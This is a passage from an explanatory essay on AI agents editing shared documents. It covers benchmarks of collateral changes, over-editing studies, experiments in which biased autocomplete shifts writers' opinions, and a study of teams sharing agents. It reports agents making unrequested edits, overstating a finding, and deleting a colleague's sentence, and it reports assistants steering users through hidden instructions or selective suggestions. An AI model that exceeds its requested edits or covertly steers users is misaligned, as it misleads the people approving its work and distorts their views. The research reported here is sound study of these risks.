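The third way to save time is to have the agent ask only when a mistake could be serious. This resembles Horvitz's rule, except that the developer usually decides in advance which actions count as risky. A simple example is Claude's "Accept all edits" mode, which makes exceptions for new links, web images and file access. Software can easily recognise these actions, and mistakes with them can cause problems beyond the text, such as showing a confidential report to outsiders. These exceptions would not have helped Ruth, because an ordinary text edit changed her sentence.

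A filter for a grant report would have to judge changes by their meaning. It could flag any change to a number, a name, a quotation or a word such as "all", "some" or "not", and any deletion outside the passage the writer selected. Those rules would have caught both of the agent's mistakes in the report. They would miss a change from "may help" to "helps", and nobody would read that change, because the filter is there to let people skip whatever it doesn't flag. If the filter catches each bad change 80% of the time and the agent makes two, the chance that it flags both is 64%, and the person reviewing them could still overlook one.

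People can also get used to requests for approval. When the Tom's Guide reviewer asked Claude to restructure a document, Claude first asked for permission to run a script, and the reviewer granted it. Most writers can't judge a script, so they can only choose whether to continue. Asking them about a changed number gives them a decision they can make.

It also matters who is asked to approve a change. Ruth wrote the sentence about reading scores and would have rejected the new version in a few seconds, without opening the scores. Tomasz would have needed three minutes with the file, if he had thought to check it. But Claude's approval cards appear in the sidebar of the person who started the agent, so they would go to Tomasz. Tracked changes stay in the document, where Ruth can judge them unless someone has already accepted them.

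## What agents change without being asked to

Tomasz's agent made a collateral change when it deleted Ines's sentence about unspent money. It also overstated Ruth's finding about reading scores, inside the chapter he had asked it to edit. Researchers have begun to measure this kind of damage with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks for comparing systems. The results range from alarming to fairly reassuring, depending largely on the task.

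### An edit and its inverse

The most alarming figures come from *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026). Its benchmark, DELEGATE-52, simulates someone who repeatedly hands a document to a language model without checking the results. It contains 310 work environments from 52 fields, including accounting, cookery, crystallography and programming. Each environment has a real plain-text document of a few pages from the web, five to ten editing tasks, and some related files that the tasks don't require.

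Testing an edit normally requires somebody to prepare a correct answer. Laban and colleagues avoid this by pairing each edit with its inverse. The model carries out one instruction. Then, in a new session with no memory of the first, it carries out another that reverses the edit. A perfect model would restore the original document, so the researchers only have to compare the result with the original.

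One of the documents is an accounting ledger from Hack Club, a non-profit. In one task, the model splits the ledger into files by type of expense, then merges them into a single file in date order.

| Date | Expense | Type | Original | After the round trip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 March | Pizza | Food | $84 | $84 |
| 5 March | Train tickets | Travel | $210 | $210 |
| 5 March | Laptop repair | Equipment | $120 | Missing |
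| 9 March | Snacks | Food | $36 | $36 |
| 12 March | Hotel | Travel | $340 | $430 |

Three of the five entries are intact. If the score is the share of intact entries, it is 0.6, a loss of 0.4. Laban and colleagues divide such losses into deletion and corruption. Four of the five entries are still present, so deletion accounts for 1 − 0.8 = 0.2 and corruption for 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2. A reader might notice that the new ledger is shorter, but would have less reason to question the hotel charge, because $430 is as plausible as $340.

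The real scoring is more detailed and differs by field. For a recipe, the ingredients and the steps count for 40% each and the tips for 20%. Changing 200 grams of butter to 800 grams lowers the score, but changing it to 0.2 kilograms doesn't.

The full test chains ten round trips, or 20 interactions. The model works through the available edits in random order and starts again when they run out. The reconstruction score after *k* interactions, RS@*k* = sim(*s*, *ŝ*), measures how similar the document after *k*/2 round trips (*ŝ*) is to the original (*s*). It ranges from 0 to 1, and the results below give it as a percentage.

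### Rare but large failures

Laban and colleagues tested 19 models, which on average lost half the content by the end. The three best lost about a quarter. The last two columns below cover large failures, which are single round trips that lowered the score by at least 10 points.

| Model | After 2 interactions | After 10 | After 20 | Runs with a large failure | Share of loss from large failures |
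|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8% | 86.6% | 80.9% | 38.1% | 86.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2% | 79.5% | 73.1% | 49.7% | 86.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.3% | 79.4% | 71.5% | 55.2% | 80.9% |

Opus 4.6's final score of 73.1% after 20 interactions corresponds to an average loss of about 1.6% per interaction (0.731^(1/20) ≈ 0.984), but most of the loss came in a few large steps. Ignoring occasional recoveries, an average run lost 30.9 points, 26.6 from large failures and about 4 from smaller losses. Only about half of the runs had a large failure, so those runs lost around 54 points each that way (26.6 ÷ 0.497). Few documents therefore probably scored close to the average.

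This makes it hard to judge an agent from a short trial. In 86% of Opus 4.6's runs, the first round trip caused no large failure, but 42% of those runs had one in the next nine round trips. A writer who carefully checked the two edits in the first round trip might reasonably stop checking and miss a later failure.

Better models also made errors that were harder to spot. Deletions accounted for 70% to 73% of the loss in the weakest models, but 22% to 27% in the two Claude models. The rest was content that was still there but wrong.

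### What makes the damage worse

The researchers considered a model ready for unsupervised work in a field if it still scored at least 98% after 20 interactions. In Python programming, 17 of the 19 models reached that level. Most models fell short in every other field, and even Gemini 3.1 Pro reached it in only 11 of the 52 fields. In a separate analysis of GPT-5.2, documents with more ordinary prose tended to degrade more, though the effect was small.

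GPT-5.4 scored lower on longer documents. In five fields, it edited versions of the same documents that ranged from about 1,000 to about 10,000 tokens. After two interactions, it scored 97.3% on the shortest versions and 90.1% on the longest. After 20 interactions, it scored 91.4% on the shortest and 59.9% on the longest.

Irrelevant files also lowered scores. When Laban and colleagues removed them, GPT-5.4's final score rose from 71.5% to 77.8%, and three other models gained about 3 to 8 points. Giving an agent a whole folder of old reports in case it needs them may therefore increase the risk of mistakes.

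All four GPT models did worse, by 3 to 9 points, when the researchers gave them basic tools for reading files, writing files and running code. With the tools, the models had to process two to five times as much text. They also often wrote the new files out themselves instead of using a program, which can change one line of a file without touching the others. A model that writes out a whole file has to reproduce every sentence in it, including those it has no reason to change.

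### Objections to the test

People don't normally split a ledger and merge it again, let alone make ten round trips of such edits. The method also excludes any edit without an exact inverse, such as shortening a chapter, which is what Tomasz wanted. The score doesn't distinguish unrequested changes from failures to carry out the edit. In the invented ledger, the model had to copy the hotel entry to split the file, so the wrong amount could count as either.

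The method can also score a model too highly, because a model that carries out only part of an edit has less to reverse. Laban and colleagues had GPT-5.4 judge 12,409 editing steps, and it classified about 17% as partial attempts. It found at least a partial attempt in about 94% of steps, so failure to attempt the edits is not the main cause of the low scores.

Another objection is that office products surround a model with better software than these tests did. Microsoft, which employs the researchers and sells such products, raised it in a clarification, *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability*. It describes DELEGATE-52 as a stress test that does not measure task success or what users get out of a system. It repeats the main result, a loss of roughly 19% to 34% for strong models over 20 interactions and less than 1% for Python, but says current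 products can reduce the damage with repeated checks, specialised tools and human oversight.

Microsoft gives no measurements to support this, though it is plausible for some documents. A program that added up the invented ledger would get $790 before the round trip and $760 after it, and could then stop the agent. The sentence about reading scores has no total to check, so a person would have to catch any error, and reviewers often miss plausible ones.

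The tested models are also no longer the newest. Laban and colleagues themselves point to rapid progress, from 14.7% for GPT-4o to 71.5% for GPT-5.4, which was released 16 months after the version of GPT-4o they tested. Later benchmarks cover some newer models and more realistic software, and most check the requested change separately from the rest of the file.

### Checking the rest of the file

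*DocOps* (Jiang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) found that the software around a model makes a large difference. Its 210 tasks use Word, Excel, PowerPoint and PDF files, and range from a single edit to work across several documents. A program checks that each finished file contains the requested changes and that specified other parts stayed the same. GPT-5.5 passed 13.8% of the tasks when it could use only a fixed set of document commands, and 67.1% when it worked through Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, with written guides to each file type.

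Even this best combination failed a third of the tasks. Longer jobs were much harder. Averaged over all the software it was tested with, GPT-5.5 passed 72.5% of single edits but 23.7% of tasks that drew on several documents. Across all models, the pass rate for long jobs in one file was 20.3% in Word and 5.8% in Excel, where a single mistake can spread through formulas to other cells.

Jiang and colleagues describe a common failure they call destructive editing, in which the agent makes a local change but breaks part of the document's structure, such as a formula, a table or the heading hierarchy. The most common failures, however, were in the requested work itself, such as a spreadsheet with plausible numbers where the task required formulas, so the failure rate does not measure how often agents make unrequested changes. A human checker agreed with the checking program on 122 of 128 sampled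 results, so faulty checking is unlikely to explain most of the failures.

*The Last Mile Is the File* (Wu and Wu, 2026) comes closer to measuring collateral changes alone. Its benchmark, OfficeEditBench, has 170 tasks, each with a list of what must change and what must not. Wu and Wu tested three agent products, and a product passed a task only if every check succeeded.

| Tasks | WorkBuddy | Doubao | Codex |
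|---|---|---|---|
| Easy: a local edit in one file | 43 of 50 | 29 of 50 | 42 of 50 |
| Medium: business edits, some with linked files | 37 of 70 | 35 of 70 | 44 of 70 |
| Hard: a spreadsheet, a presentation and a document together | 0 of 50 | 0 of 50 | 0 of 50 |

Codex made the requested change in all 50 easy tasks, but it failed eight of them because a hidden worksheet had become visible. How much this matters depends on whether the sheet holds, say, salaries or a list of menu options. In the medium tasks, Codex met every check on the requested work 49 times, but five of those files (10%) failed a check on something that should have stayed the same. WorkBuddy met every check on the requested work 45 times, and eight of those files (18%) failed a check of that kind.

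Side effects alone can't explain the zeros for the hard tasks, because neither Doubao nor Codex ever passed all the checks on the requested work. No independent people have confirmed the program's verdicts, and in one case it rejected a correct figure because the reference answer had been rounded. The products also had different rules for retries, so the table is a poor basis for choosing between them.

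#### Changes that have to spread

OfficeEditBench also shows that leaving the rest of a document alone can cause problems. In one task, the agent must correct California's electricity total from 20,705,477 to 20,075,477 megawatt-hours. The new figure has to appear in a spreadsheet, a presentation chart and the conclusions based on them, while the original source records must stay unchanged. WorkBuddy did all of this correctly.

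WorkBuddy did worse when the change was to a rule. In one task, the new rule was to count any delay of 15 minutes or more as late. WorkBuddy changed the rule but still described a flight that was exactly 15 minutes late as on time. In another task, it changed a deadline to 30 days after acceptance but also dropped the requirement for a compliant invoice. WorkBuddy's operator also reported that the agent had replaced a formula for an average with its current value, which was correct that day but would no longer update.

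A change outside the passage a writer names may be a mistake or a necessary consequence of the requested edit. If Tomasz's agent cuts a table from the results chapter, it should also remove a reference to that table from the budget chapter. An agent that can edit only the results chapter would leave the reference in place, but it could tell Ines about it.

#### Small edits in simple documents

*WordEval* (Park, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports the most encouraging results. It tests agents on 642 cases, using Word documents made for the test. Of these cases, 546 require a single edit, such as putting a word in bold, and the other 96 require several. Claude Opus 5, working through the coding agent Claude Code, passed 87.1%, while the seven other AI systems scored between 44.5% and 66.7%. Three people who did the same tasks by hand in Word, and could look up help for a second attempt, averaged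 82.8%.

Park and colleagues then examined the 59 valid files in which Opus 5 had made an error. Most had a wrong setting or a fault in the structure of the requested element. Four had a change in the wrong place, and one had a change nobody had requested. These five files are less than 1% of the 642 cases.

This probably underestimates the problem in ordinary documents. Each file received only one label, even if it had several faults. The program protected only the features relevant to each task, and the documents contained little besides what the task needed. On WordInferBench, Ding and colleagues' benchmark of real Word files, the best system damaged something outside its target in about a tenth of the tasks where it had to infer the formatting. That system used an older model, so we can't tell from the two results how much of the difference is due to the documents.

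The benchmarks consistently show that combined edits are harder. All eight AI systems in WordEval did worse when a case required several changes, though Opus 5 lost only about 3 points. An agent is safest to use for a single clear request in a short document and riskiest for a long series of large changes without checks.

None of these tests had colleagues working in the document at the same time, so they leave out stale edits. They also don't measure how serious a collateral change is for the person whose text it affects. A benchmark might count deleting Ines's sentence as one failed check, the same as making a hidden worksheet visible.

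### Changing more than the task requires

An agent can also edit the right passage but change too much of it. Zhu, Lim and Kan (2026), in *When Models Edit Too Much*, call this over-editing and measure it in code, where it is easier to define. They planted one or two small errors in each of 400 short, working Python functions and asked models to fix them. Because the researchers had planted the errors, they knew the smallest possible repair.

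The distance *d* between two versions is their edit distance in tokens, divided by the length of the longer version. PRELUDE also uses token edit distance to measure a writer's corrections. If *C* is the faulty code, *G* the smallest repair and *M* the model's repair, the excess is *d*(*M*, *C*) − *d*(*G*, *C*). An excess of zero means the model changed no more than necessary.

The same calculation works for a sentence, with words as tokens. Suppose the report says "Attendance at the clubs rose by 12% over the year", and the figure should be 15%. Changing the number replaces one word in ten, a distance of 0.1. If an agent instead writes "Club attendance rose by 15% over the year", the change takes five operations, a distance of 0.5, so the excess is 0.4. Both corrected versions are accurate, but Ruth would have to read the second more carefully to check that the rest of the sentence still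 meant the same thing.

In one of the Python tasks, changing one line was enough to fix the error. GPT-5.4 deleted five lines and added 60, mostly to handle problems that the task had not mentioned. Its version passed the same five tests as the one-line repair. Some large repairs are legitimate alternatives, so one person examined 100 of them without knowing which model had written each. About 82% of the repairs this person could judge contained unnecessary edits.

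Over-editing can also change what the code does. Zhu and colleagues used GPT-5.5 to classify 530 of the largest repairs that passed the tests. About a third changed the function's output or its effects elsewhere in ways the tests missed. Something similar happened to Ruth's sentence about reading scores.

#### Telling the model to keep the rest

The simplest remedy for unrequested changes is to ask the model to preserve the original. Zhu and colleagues ran 50 combinations of models and settings with two versions of a request. The first asked the model to fix a function, and the second also told it to keep as much of the original code as possible.

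| | Fix the function | Fix it and keep the original code |
|---|---|---|
| Average excess | 0.195 | 0.131 |
| Share of repairs that passed the tests | – | 2.3 percentage points higher |

The extra words reduced the average excess by about a third, and all 50 combinations improved. Slightly more repairs passed the tests, so the extra words did not make the models less likely to fix the error. GPT-5.5's excess at its high reasoning setting fell from 0.299 to 0.159. Claude Opus 4.7's excess hardly changed because its repairs were already small.

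Developers can also train models to make smaller changes. When Zhu and colleagues trained a small model only to produce correct repairs, its average excess was 0.189. When they also penalised unnecessary changes, the excess fell to 0.050, and the share of correct repairs rose from 73.5% to 78.2%. This suggests that models rewrite too much partly because of what their developers reward.

These results may not carry over to prose, because making a paragraph clearer has no single smallest correct edit, whereas a planted error has a known repair. Tomasz also wanted a shorter chapter, so he could not simply have told his agent to keep as much as possible. He could have told it to delete whole sentences and leave the others unchanged. The chapter might have read less smoothly, but a program could then have compared each remaining sentence with the original and flagged "Reading scores rose across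 the participating schools" as one Ruth had not written.

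## How AI suggestions shape text that the writer approves

An agent's suggestions can influence a writer even if the writer reads and approves every one. Researchers have measured how AI help affects writers' sense of ownership, opinions and style. Most of the experiments used short suggestions, like autocomplete, so they are only indirect evidence about agents that draft or revise whole passages.

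### Whose text it feels like

People who use machine-written text often don't feel that it is theirs, but they put their names on it anyway. Draxler, Werner and colleagues (2023), in *The AI Ghostwriter Effect*, asked 30 people to publish four postcards from New York on a website. Participants wrote one postcard themselves, and GPT-3 wrote the other three. Participants could change up to 30 words of one GPT-3 postcard and choose another from three versions, but they had to take the last as it was.

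Participants felt significantly less ownership of all three AI postcards than of the one they wrote themselves. Yet for each kind of AI postcard, only six or seven of the 30 named the AI as an author. Editing a text gave participants a stronger sense of control than choosing or accepting one, but not significantly more ownership. However, the sample was small, and 30 words leaves little room to rework a postcard of 100 to 200 words.

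Zhang, Bu and Dhillon tested an on-request editor with 176 people. It offered one sentence at a time. Each participant wrote an email without help, a project proposal with generic suggestions, and a cover letter with suggestions from "Emma", introduced as a style and tone coach. Half the participants also supplied a sample of their own writing. A language model listed five features of the sample's style, and the software instructed the assistant to imitate them.

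After each task, participants rated their ownership of the text, responsibility for it, and personal and emotional connection to it. On the resulting 7-point scale, ownership was 1.03 points lower for the proposal and 0.85 points lower for the cover letter than for the email. Participants also rated the two assisted tasks about 0.9 points less demanding. The fall in ownership depended on whether the suggestions imitated the writer's style.

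| Change in ownership compared with the email | Proposal, generic suggestions | Cover letter, "Emma" |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestions did not imitate the writer's style | −1.15 | −1.23 |
| Suggestions imitated the writer's style | −0.91 | −0.47 |

Presenting the assistant as a coach did not prevent the fall. Imitating the writer's style clearly helped only in combination with Emma. Zhang, Bu and Dhillon report an overall gain of 0.43 points from imitation, but this is an average over all three tasks, including the email, for which nobody received suggestions. Draxler and colleagues compared a version of GPT-3 trained on participants' own writing with a standard version that they only described as personalised. They found no gain, but they had about 15 people in each group.

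The larger study's main weakness is that nobody wrote a proposal or cover letter without AI. People may feel differently about a job application than about an email proposing a software partnership, regardless of who helps them, so part of the fall could come from the difference between the tasks.

Zhang, Bu and Dhillon recommend four design patterns besides offering help only on request: keep suggestions short, imitate the writer's style, present the assistant as a coach for tone and audience, and show suggested text in a different colour until the writer accepts it. Their study provides some evidence about style and coaching. Both assisted tasks used short suggestions in a different colour, so the study can't show whether either feature protects ownership.

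### An assistant with an opinion

*Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023) tested whether autocomplete can change what people think. The researchers asked 1,506 people in the United States to write at least five sentences on whether social media is good for society. About a third wrote without help. The rest had a GPT-3-based assistant that suggested how to continue whenever they paused. The researchers gave the model hidden instructions to argue, for one group, that social media is good for society and, for the other, that it is bad.

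Independent judges then labelled each sentence, and the researchers scored it 1 if it called social media good, −1 if it called it bad, and 0 if it argued both or neither. In each assisted group, the average score was about 0.29 closer to the assistant's view than in the group without help, or half a standard deviation (*d* = 0.5), the usual measure of how widely scores vary. Convenience explains some of this difference, since the difference was 0.38 among people who finished in under 160 seconds, but it was still 0.20 among those who took four to six minutes.

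Participants' own opinions moved less than their texts. In a survey after the task, 45% of those with the favourable assistant said social media was good for society, compared with 35% of those who wrote without help (*d* = 0.22). The critical assistant had a similar effect in the other direction (*d* = 0.19). Few participants noticed the bias. Only 10% of those who probably shared the assistant's view, and 30% of those who probably disagreed with it, thought its suggestions were unbalanced.

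Jakesch and colleagues deliberately made their test extreme. They gave the model a hidden instruction to favor one view, but in early trials its suggestions shifted toward the opposite view when participants argued strongly for it. The researchers therefore inserted the instruction again just before the last sentence of each participant's text. An ordinary assistant, without such an instruction, may be more likely to reinforce a writer's existing opinion than to replace it.

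A follow-up in *Science Advances* in March 2026 tested more divisive questions, including the death penalty and voting rights for felons. More than 2,500 people took part in two experiments, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. On a 5-point scale, those who saw biased suggestions ended up almost half a point closer to the AI's position than those who did not.

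The shift also appeared among people who had accepted none of the suggestions. These people selected themselves into that group, but this probably doesn't explain their shift. In the 2023 experiment, people who disagreed with the assistant accepted fewer suggestions, so those who accepted none probably started further from the AI's view.

Digital Watch's *Biased AI suggestions shift societal attitudes* reports that the suggestions changed opinions more than pre-written arguments did, which suggests that participants did more than learn new arguments. The researchers think people come to believe a view by writing it themselves. That fits the comparison with pre-written arguments, but it is harder to apply to participants who accepted no suggestions, unless the suggestions also affected what they wrote in their own words.

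#### Whether warnings help

Warning people about the bias did not protect them from it. Mor Naaman, who worked on both studies, says in Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn’t just change how you write* that the team warned participants before or after they wrote, but "nothing helped". A disclaimer like those on commercial chatbots made no difference either. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) reports a similar result for chatbots that side with the user in personal problems. The labels changed what people thought of the AI, but not its effect on them.

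A warning may fail because it is too general. A writer who knows that an assistant is biased still has to judge each suggestion, and the warning gives no reason to reject one that seems true. *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks* (2026) found that people relied less on an AI when the researchers presented it as having values. This framing may be more useful than a disclaimer, but people can rely less on suggestions and still be influenced by them, as were the people who accepted none.

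### Towards the same style

AI suggestions may make texts more alike, but this is harder to measure than it seems. A text can move closer to the AI's style without becoming more like other people's texts, for example if the AI writes differently for each person.

*Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) measured only how similar people's texts were to the AI's. Its 47 participants wrote with and without an AI suggestion. The number of words a participant's text shared with the AI's, divided by the number of different words in both together, rose from 0.093 without the suggestion to 0.108 with it. For two texts with 100 different words each, that is an increase from about 17 shared words to between 19 and 20. Participants' texts also matched the AI's attitude to particular aspects of the topic more often with the suggestion (0.092) than without it (0.040). Similarity of overall meaning did not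 increase significantly.

Zhang, Bu and Dhillon noticed a more direct kind of convergence in the cover letters in their study. Unless the assistant imitated the writer's style, it tended to suggest the same stock phrases, such as "leverage my technical expertise and innovative mindset". Some suggestions also sounded more confident than the text around them. But everyone was applying to the same invented company, and the researchers had instructed Emma to use "enhanced vocabulary" and convey enthusiasm, so some of the similarity must come from the task and the instructions. A less insistent assistant might produce less of it.

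Convergence affects some writers more than others. *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha, 2024) reports an experiment in which 118 people in India and the United States completed writing tasks related to their cultures, with and without AI suggestions. The suggestions led Indian participants to adopt Western styles of writing. They also saved Americans more effort, perhaps because Americans had less to correct. In a team with members from both countries, the co-author whose style is further from the assistant's default could therefore have to spend more time editing or give up more of their own style.

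Style also influences what readers think of a writer. *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026) concludes that AI help distorts readers' impressions of writers and their views. Writers can sound more certain or more conventional than they are, even when they have approved every word.

### Influence and lost control

These effects don't necessarily mean that writers have lost control. Human editors often influence an author's style and sometimes change the author's mind, but few people would say that an author who took good advice had lost control of the book.

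People also take credit for text that they believe another person wrote. In a second study by Draxler and colleagues, 96 people received two AI-written postcards but believed that a human ghostwriter had written one of them. When participants thought the ghostwriter was human, they were more likely to feel that the postcard belonged to the ghostwriter, and the mismatch between that feeling and the name they put on the postcard was larger.

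A stronger reason for concern is that writers may choose among suggestions without controlling which ones they see. In *Reactive Writers* (2026), participants wrote with an opinionated assistant and accepted only ideas they agreed with, but the assistant had selected the ideas they saw. The researchers say their work can't strictly establish cause and effect, but it suggests how an assistant could steer people without their approving anything they think is false.

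Suppose Ines asks an agent to help explain why the charity has money left over. The agent suggests that two reading clubs started late, that books cost less than expected, or that a paid assistant left early. She chooses the late start, which is true. But the main reason is that the charity overestimated how many children would come, and the agent didn't suggest that. Ines has approved an accurate sentence that leaves out what the foundation most needs to know.

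A colleague could have led Ines in the same way, but she would probably know whether that colleague liked to avoid bad news, and she could ask why the list contained only harmless explanations. In the 2023 experiment, by contrast, most users of a heavily biased assistant did not know it was biased.

One way to tell influence from lost control is to ask whether the writer would still stand by the text after learning how the AI had influenced it. The failed warnings don't show whether writers would. People who heard about the bias after writing did not return to their earlier opinions, but they may have reconsidered the arguments and found them convincing, or not known which of their thoughts to reconsider.

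The scale of AI use is also a concern, because millions of people may use the same model, whereas different editors have different biases. Science News reports Naaman's view that a biased model could shift a whole population's opinion of a policy or a politician. That would be serious even if each writer had considered the suggestions carefully.

#### Short tasks and real work

Suggestions may influence people less in their own work than in these experiments. Participants wrote short texts for pay on topics they had not chosen. Jakesch and colleagues avoided topics on which people had entrenched opinions. Zhang, Bu and Dhillon paid a bonus of $5 or $10 for highly rated texts and told participants that advanced vocabulary and complex sentences would count, which gave them a good reason to accept polished suggestions. Ruth knows her results much better than these participants knew their topics,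 and she has to answer for them to the foundation.

The 2026 experiments weaken this objection because they covered the death penalty, on which many people already have firm opinions. Short experiments could also underestimate the effect, since a daily user of an assistant sees far more suggestions than a participant does in one session. Jakesch and colleagues asked about opinions soon after the writing task, so their results can't show whether the change lasted a week or grew with repeated use.

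#### Feeling and contribution

A weaker sense of ownership may also be accurate, since about 30% of the words in the assisted texts in Zhang, Bu and Dhillon's study came from accepted suggestions. On average, participants were still more satisfied with both assisted texts than with the email, although the tasks differed.

Conversely, writers can feel more ownership while contributing less. When the assistant imitated their style, writers rated their ownership higher, though the share of AI text rose by about five percentage points. Zhang, Bu and Dhillon take this as a sign that the suggestions had become extensions of the writers' own expression. But the imitation may also have made it harder for writers to notice which text was not theirs.

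The same ambiguity affects a feature they propose for future editors, a button that rephrases a suggestion in the writer's own style. It would help a writer who likes an idea but not its wording, and it would also make the AI's idea sound like the writer's. A company that judged its product only by how much ownership users reported could improve its results by imitating their writing style more closely, without giving them more control over the content.

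The editor's count of AI-written words doesn't solve the problem either, because it misses ideas that writers take from suggestions and express in their own words. The opinion experiments suggest that this omission is important.

### From autocomplete to whole passages

The effect on ownership probably also occurs with agents that draft whole passages, because the postcards in Draxler and colleagues' study were written entirely by AI. It is less certain how ownership changes when an agent revises a person's existing text, because neither study of ownership tested this. Ruth might still recognise her chapter as her own after forty edits, especially if the findings and their order stayed the same.

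The effect on a writer's opinions may depend on when the AI enters the work. Autocomplete suggests words before the writer has finished the sentence, whereas a revising agent starts with what the writer has already written. Naaman writes down his own thoughts before he asks AI for help, so that he knows the original idea was his. This is a sensible precaution, but the news accounts of his research do not describe it as tested.

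An agent that writes a first draft has more room to influence opinion because it can choose the arguments, their order and the conclusion before the writer has written anything. *When Stereotypes GTG* (2024) studied single-word suggestions, but it cites earlier research in which longer suggestions, up to a paragraph, influenced opinions more. An agent that drafts may therefore influence opinion more than autocomplete does, and an agent that revises may influence it less. Naaman and his colleagues did not test either kind of agent in their experiments.

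Limited evidence suggests that style changes more when the AI does more of the writing. In *Overreliance in Writing Tasks*, texts became more like the AI's mainly when it gave a complete answer, and much less when it gave a suggestion to build on. However, the complete answers were for an analytical task and the other suggestions were for a creative one, so the kind of task might explain the difference. Unlike autocomplete, an agent that revises a chapter also changes sentences the writer would never have asked for help with.

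Approval modes offer limited protection against these effects, because participants in the autocomplete experiments chose each suggestion they used. In a shared document, a suggestion may also influence people other than the person who approves it. The people in the ownership and opinion experiments wrote alone, so the results don't cover a co-author like Tomasz, who copied the agent's claim about reading scores into the summary. The editor built by Zhang, Bu and Dhillon would not have shown him that the claim came from the agent, because its grey suggestions turned black like the rest of the text once a writer accepted them.

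## How teams use agents they share

When a team shares an agent, somebody has to create it, colleagues may want to use or change it, and its suggestions may appear in anybody's chapter. Lehmann and colleagues gave 14 teams a shared editor with built-in agents for a week to see how they would handle these situations. The researchers believe this is the first study of several people working with several shared agents in one document.

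### Profiles, tasks and comments

The prototype looks much like Google Docs, with two additions. The first is the agent profile, a stored description of an agent's role and instructions that applies each time somebody uses it. A writer fills in a CV-like form with a name, role, expertise and skills, or adds free-form notes. The prototype also includes four ready-made profiles: a reviewer, an idea generator, a specialist in structure and formatting, and an English teacher. Everyone in the document can see, use and edit every profile.

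The second addition is a shared task list. A task is a reusable instruction, such as "check that every claim has a source". Writers can start a task with a button or set one of the prototype's five automatic triggers. If they don't assign an agent, a language model picks one and gives a confidence score. The software uses that agent if the score is at least 85%, and a default agent if it is lower.

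A task for the whole document runs in three steps:

1. The language model selects passages that need attention and gives a reason and a confidence score for each.
2. The software discards passages that overlap with an existing comment or score below 80%.
3. The agent writes a response to each remaining passage, which appears as a comment.

Lehmann and colleagues do not report testing whether the model's confidence scores are accurate. The software saves the chosen passages, reasons and times in the agent's profile, so a co-author can look up why an agent commented on a sentence, which Ruth couldn't do in her version history.

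Writers can also select a passage, write a comment and tag an agent by name, as they would a colleague. The agent replies in the thread. Any writer can add its proposed text to the passage or replace the passage with it, then click "approve", which closes the comment.

The agents comment instead of editing the text because co-authors may take an edit as criticism, and earlier studies had recommended presenting revisions as possibilities. Comments might not have protected Ruth's sentence about reading scores, since Tomasz could have accepted the agent's version and closed the comment before she saw it.

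### What the teams did

Twelve of the teams were pairs and two had three members. Nine worked on their own documents, and the other five wrote an assigned essay about AI in daily life. The software failed to log one team's activity, so most of the counts cover 13 teams.

| What Lehmann and colleagues counted | Total | Breakdown |
|---|---|---|
| Agents created | 39 | Between 0 and 4 per team |
| Changes to existing profiles | 11 | 10 by the profile's creator |
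| Tasks in the task list | 67 | 7 with an automatic trigger |
| Comments | 468 | 376 by agents carrying out tasks, 92 by people |
| Accepted suggestions | 152 | 136 in reply to a person's comment, 16 in comments an agent had started |

Agents running tasks left about 24 comments for every suggestion of theirs that somebody accepted. People had requested many of these comments, since they started tasks by hand 113 times, so this doesn't mean that they rejected help they hadn't asked for. But they hadn't chosen which passages the agents would comment on. An agent running a task on the whole document can comment anywhere, while a reply to a writer's own comment appears where the writer is already working. Some participants felt overwhelmed by the number of comments and ignored some of them.

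### Whose agent is it?

Anyone could edit any profile, but only one of the 11 changes was made by someone other than the profile's creator. Eleven changes are too few to prove much, and people may have had no reason to edit a profile within a week. The interviews are better evidence, because participants in 12 of the 14 teams described agents as belonging to the people who had created them.

They gave several reasons. Some thought that each writer knows best what help they need. One preferred her own agent because she knew what to expect from it and how to word her requests. Others didn't want to come back to an agent that behaved differently because a colleague had changed it. One participant said of a co-author, "I considered his agents to be him."

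Researchers had already observed similar behaviour around text. Larsen-Ledet and Korsgaard (2019), in *Territorial Functioning in Collaborative Writing*, interviewed 32 university researchers and students about writing together and examined the revision histories of some of their documents. A writing territory is the part of a shared text that co-authors treat as one person's, even if the software lets everybody change it. Lehmann and colleagues take from this work that people leave a passage alone because its author knows it best and because changing it could harm their relationship with the author. The thesis *Expressing Territoriality In Online Collaborative Environments* describes something similar on Wikipedia, where a small group of lead users let other editors know they felt a sense of ownership.

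Both explanations also fit agent profiles, since a profile is a piece of writing that reveals what its author needs and worries about. Suppose Ruth creates an agent to check her evidence and tells it never to turn an exact count into a general statement. If Tomasz deletes that rule because it keeps chapters long, he changes every later run Ruth starts. She would notice a missing sentence in her chapter more easily than a missing rule in a profile she rarely opens.

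Teams were much less possessive about using the agents. In 11 of the 14 teams, participants said it was fine to use an agent that someone else had created. They also treated the agents' suggestions as shared. Of the 136 accepted suggestions that replied to a person's comment, someone other than the commenter accepted 48 (35%).

Personal profiles are an awkward place for rules that should apply to everyone, such as leaving figures unchanged. A team could keep those rules in a separate file that every agent reads. The research team in *Shared Understanding in Human-AI Teams* (2026) does roughly this, storing its goals and specifications in a shared workspace. It has also set up agents to put explicit markers around the text they add to papers, so co-authors can tell it from text people wrote.

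### One agent or several

Participants disagreed, often with their own co-authors, about how many agents a team needs. Fourteen gave reasons for having one agent and 20 for having several; some argued for both.

People who preferred one agent mostly cared about speed. They didn't want to spend time describing a second agent when the first could already do the job, and some found that the agents they created gave similar answers. That similarity is unsurprising because every agent ran on the same language model, GPT-4o mini. A profile changes the model's instructions but doesn't give it new abilities.

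Those who preferred several agents wanted different viewpoints. For example, they asked agents to respond as a professor or as a reviewer from another research community. Some also thought a profile with a detailed role would save time later because they could write shorter requests.

These preferences are compatible if they apply to different jobs. A second grammar checker running on the same model adds little, but an agent told to read the grant report as a sceptical foundation officer might ask why there is money left over. The study did not measure whether agents with such roles improved the texts or found more problems, so the argument for using several agents is based on what participants valued.

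### Suggestions as team work

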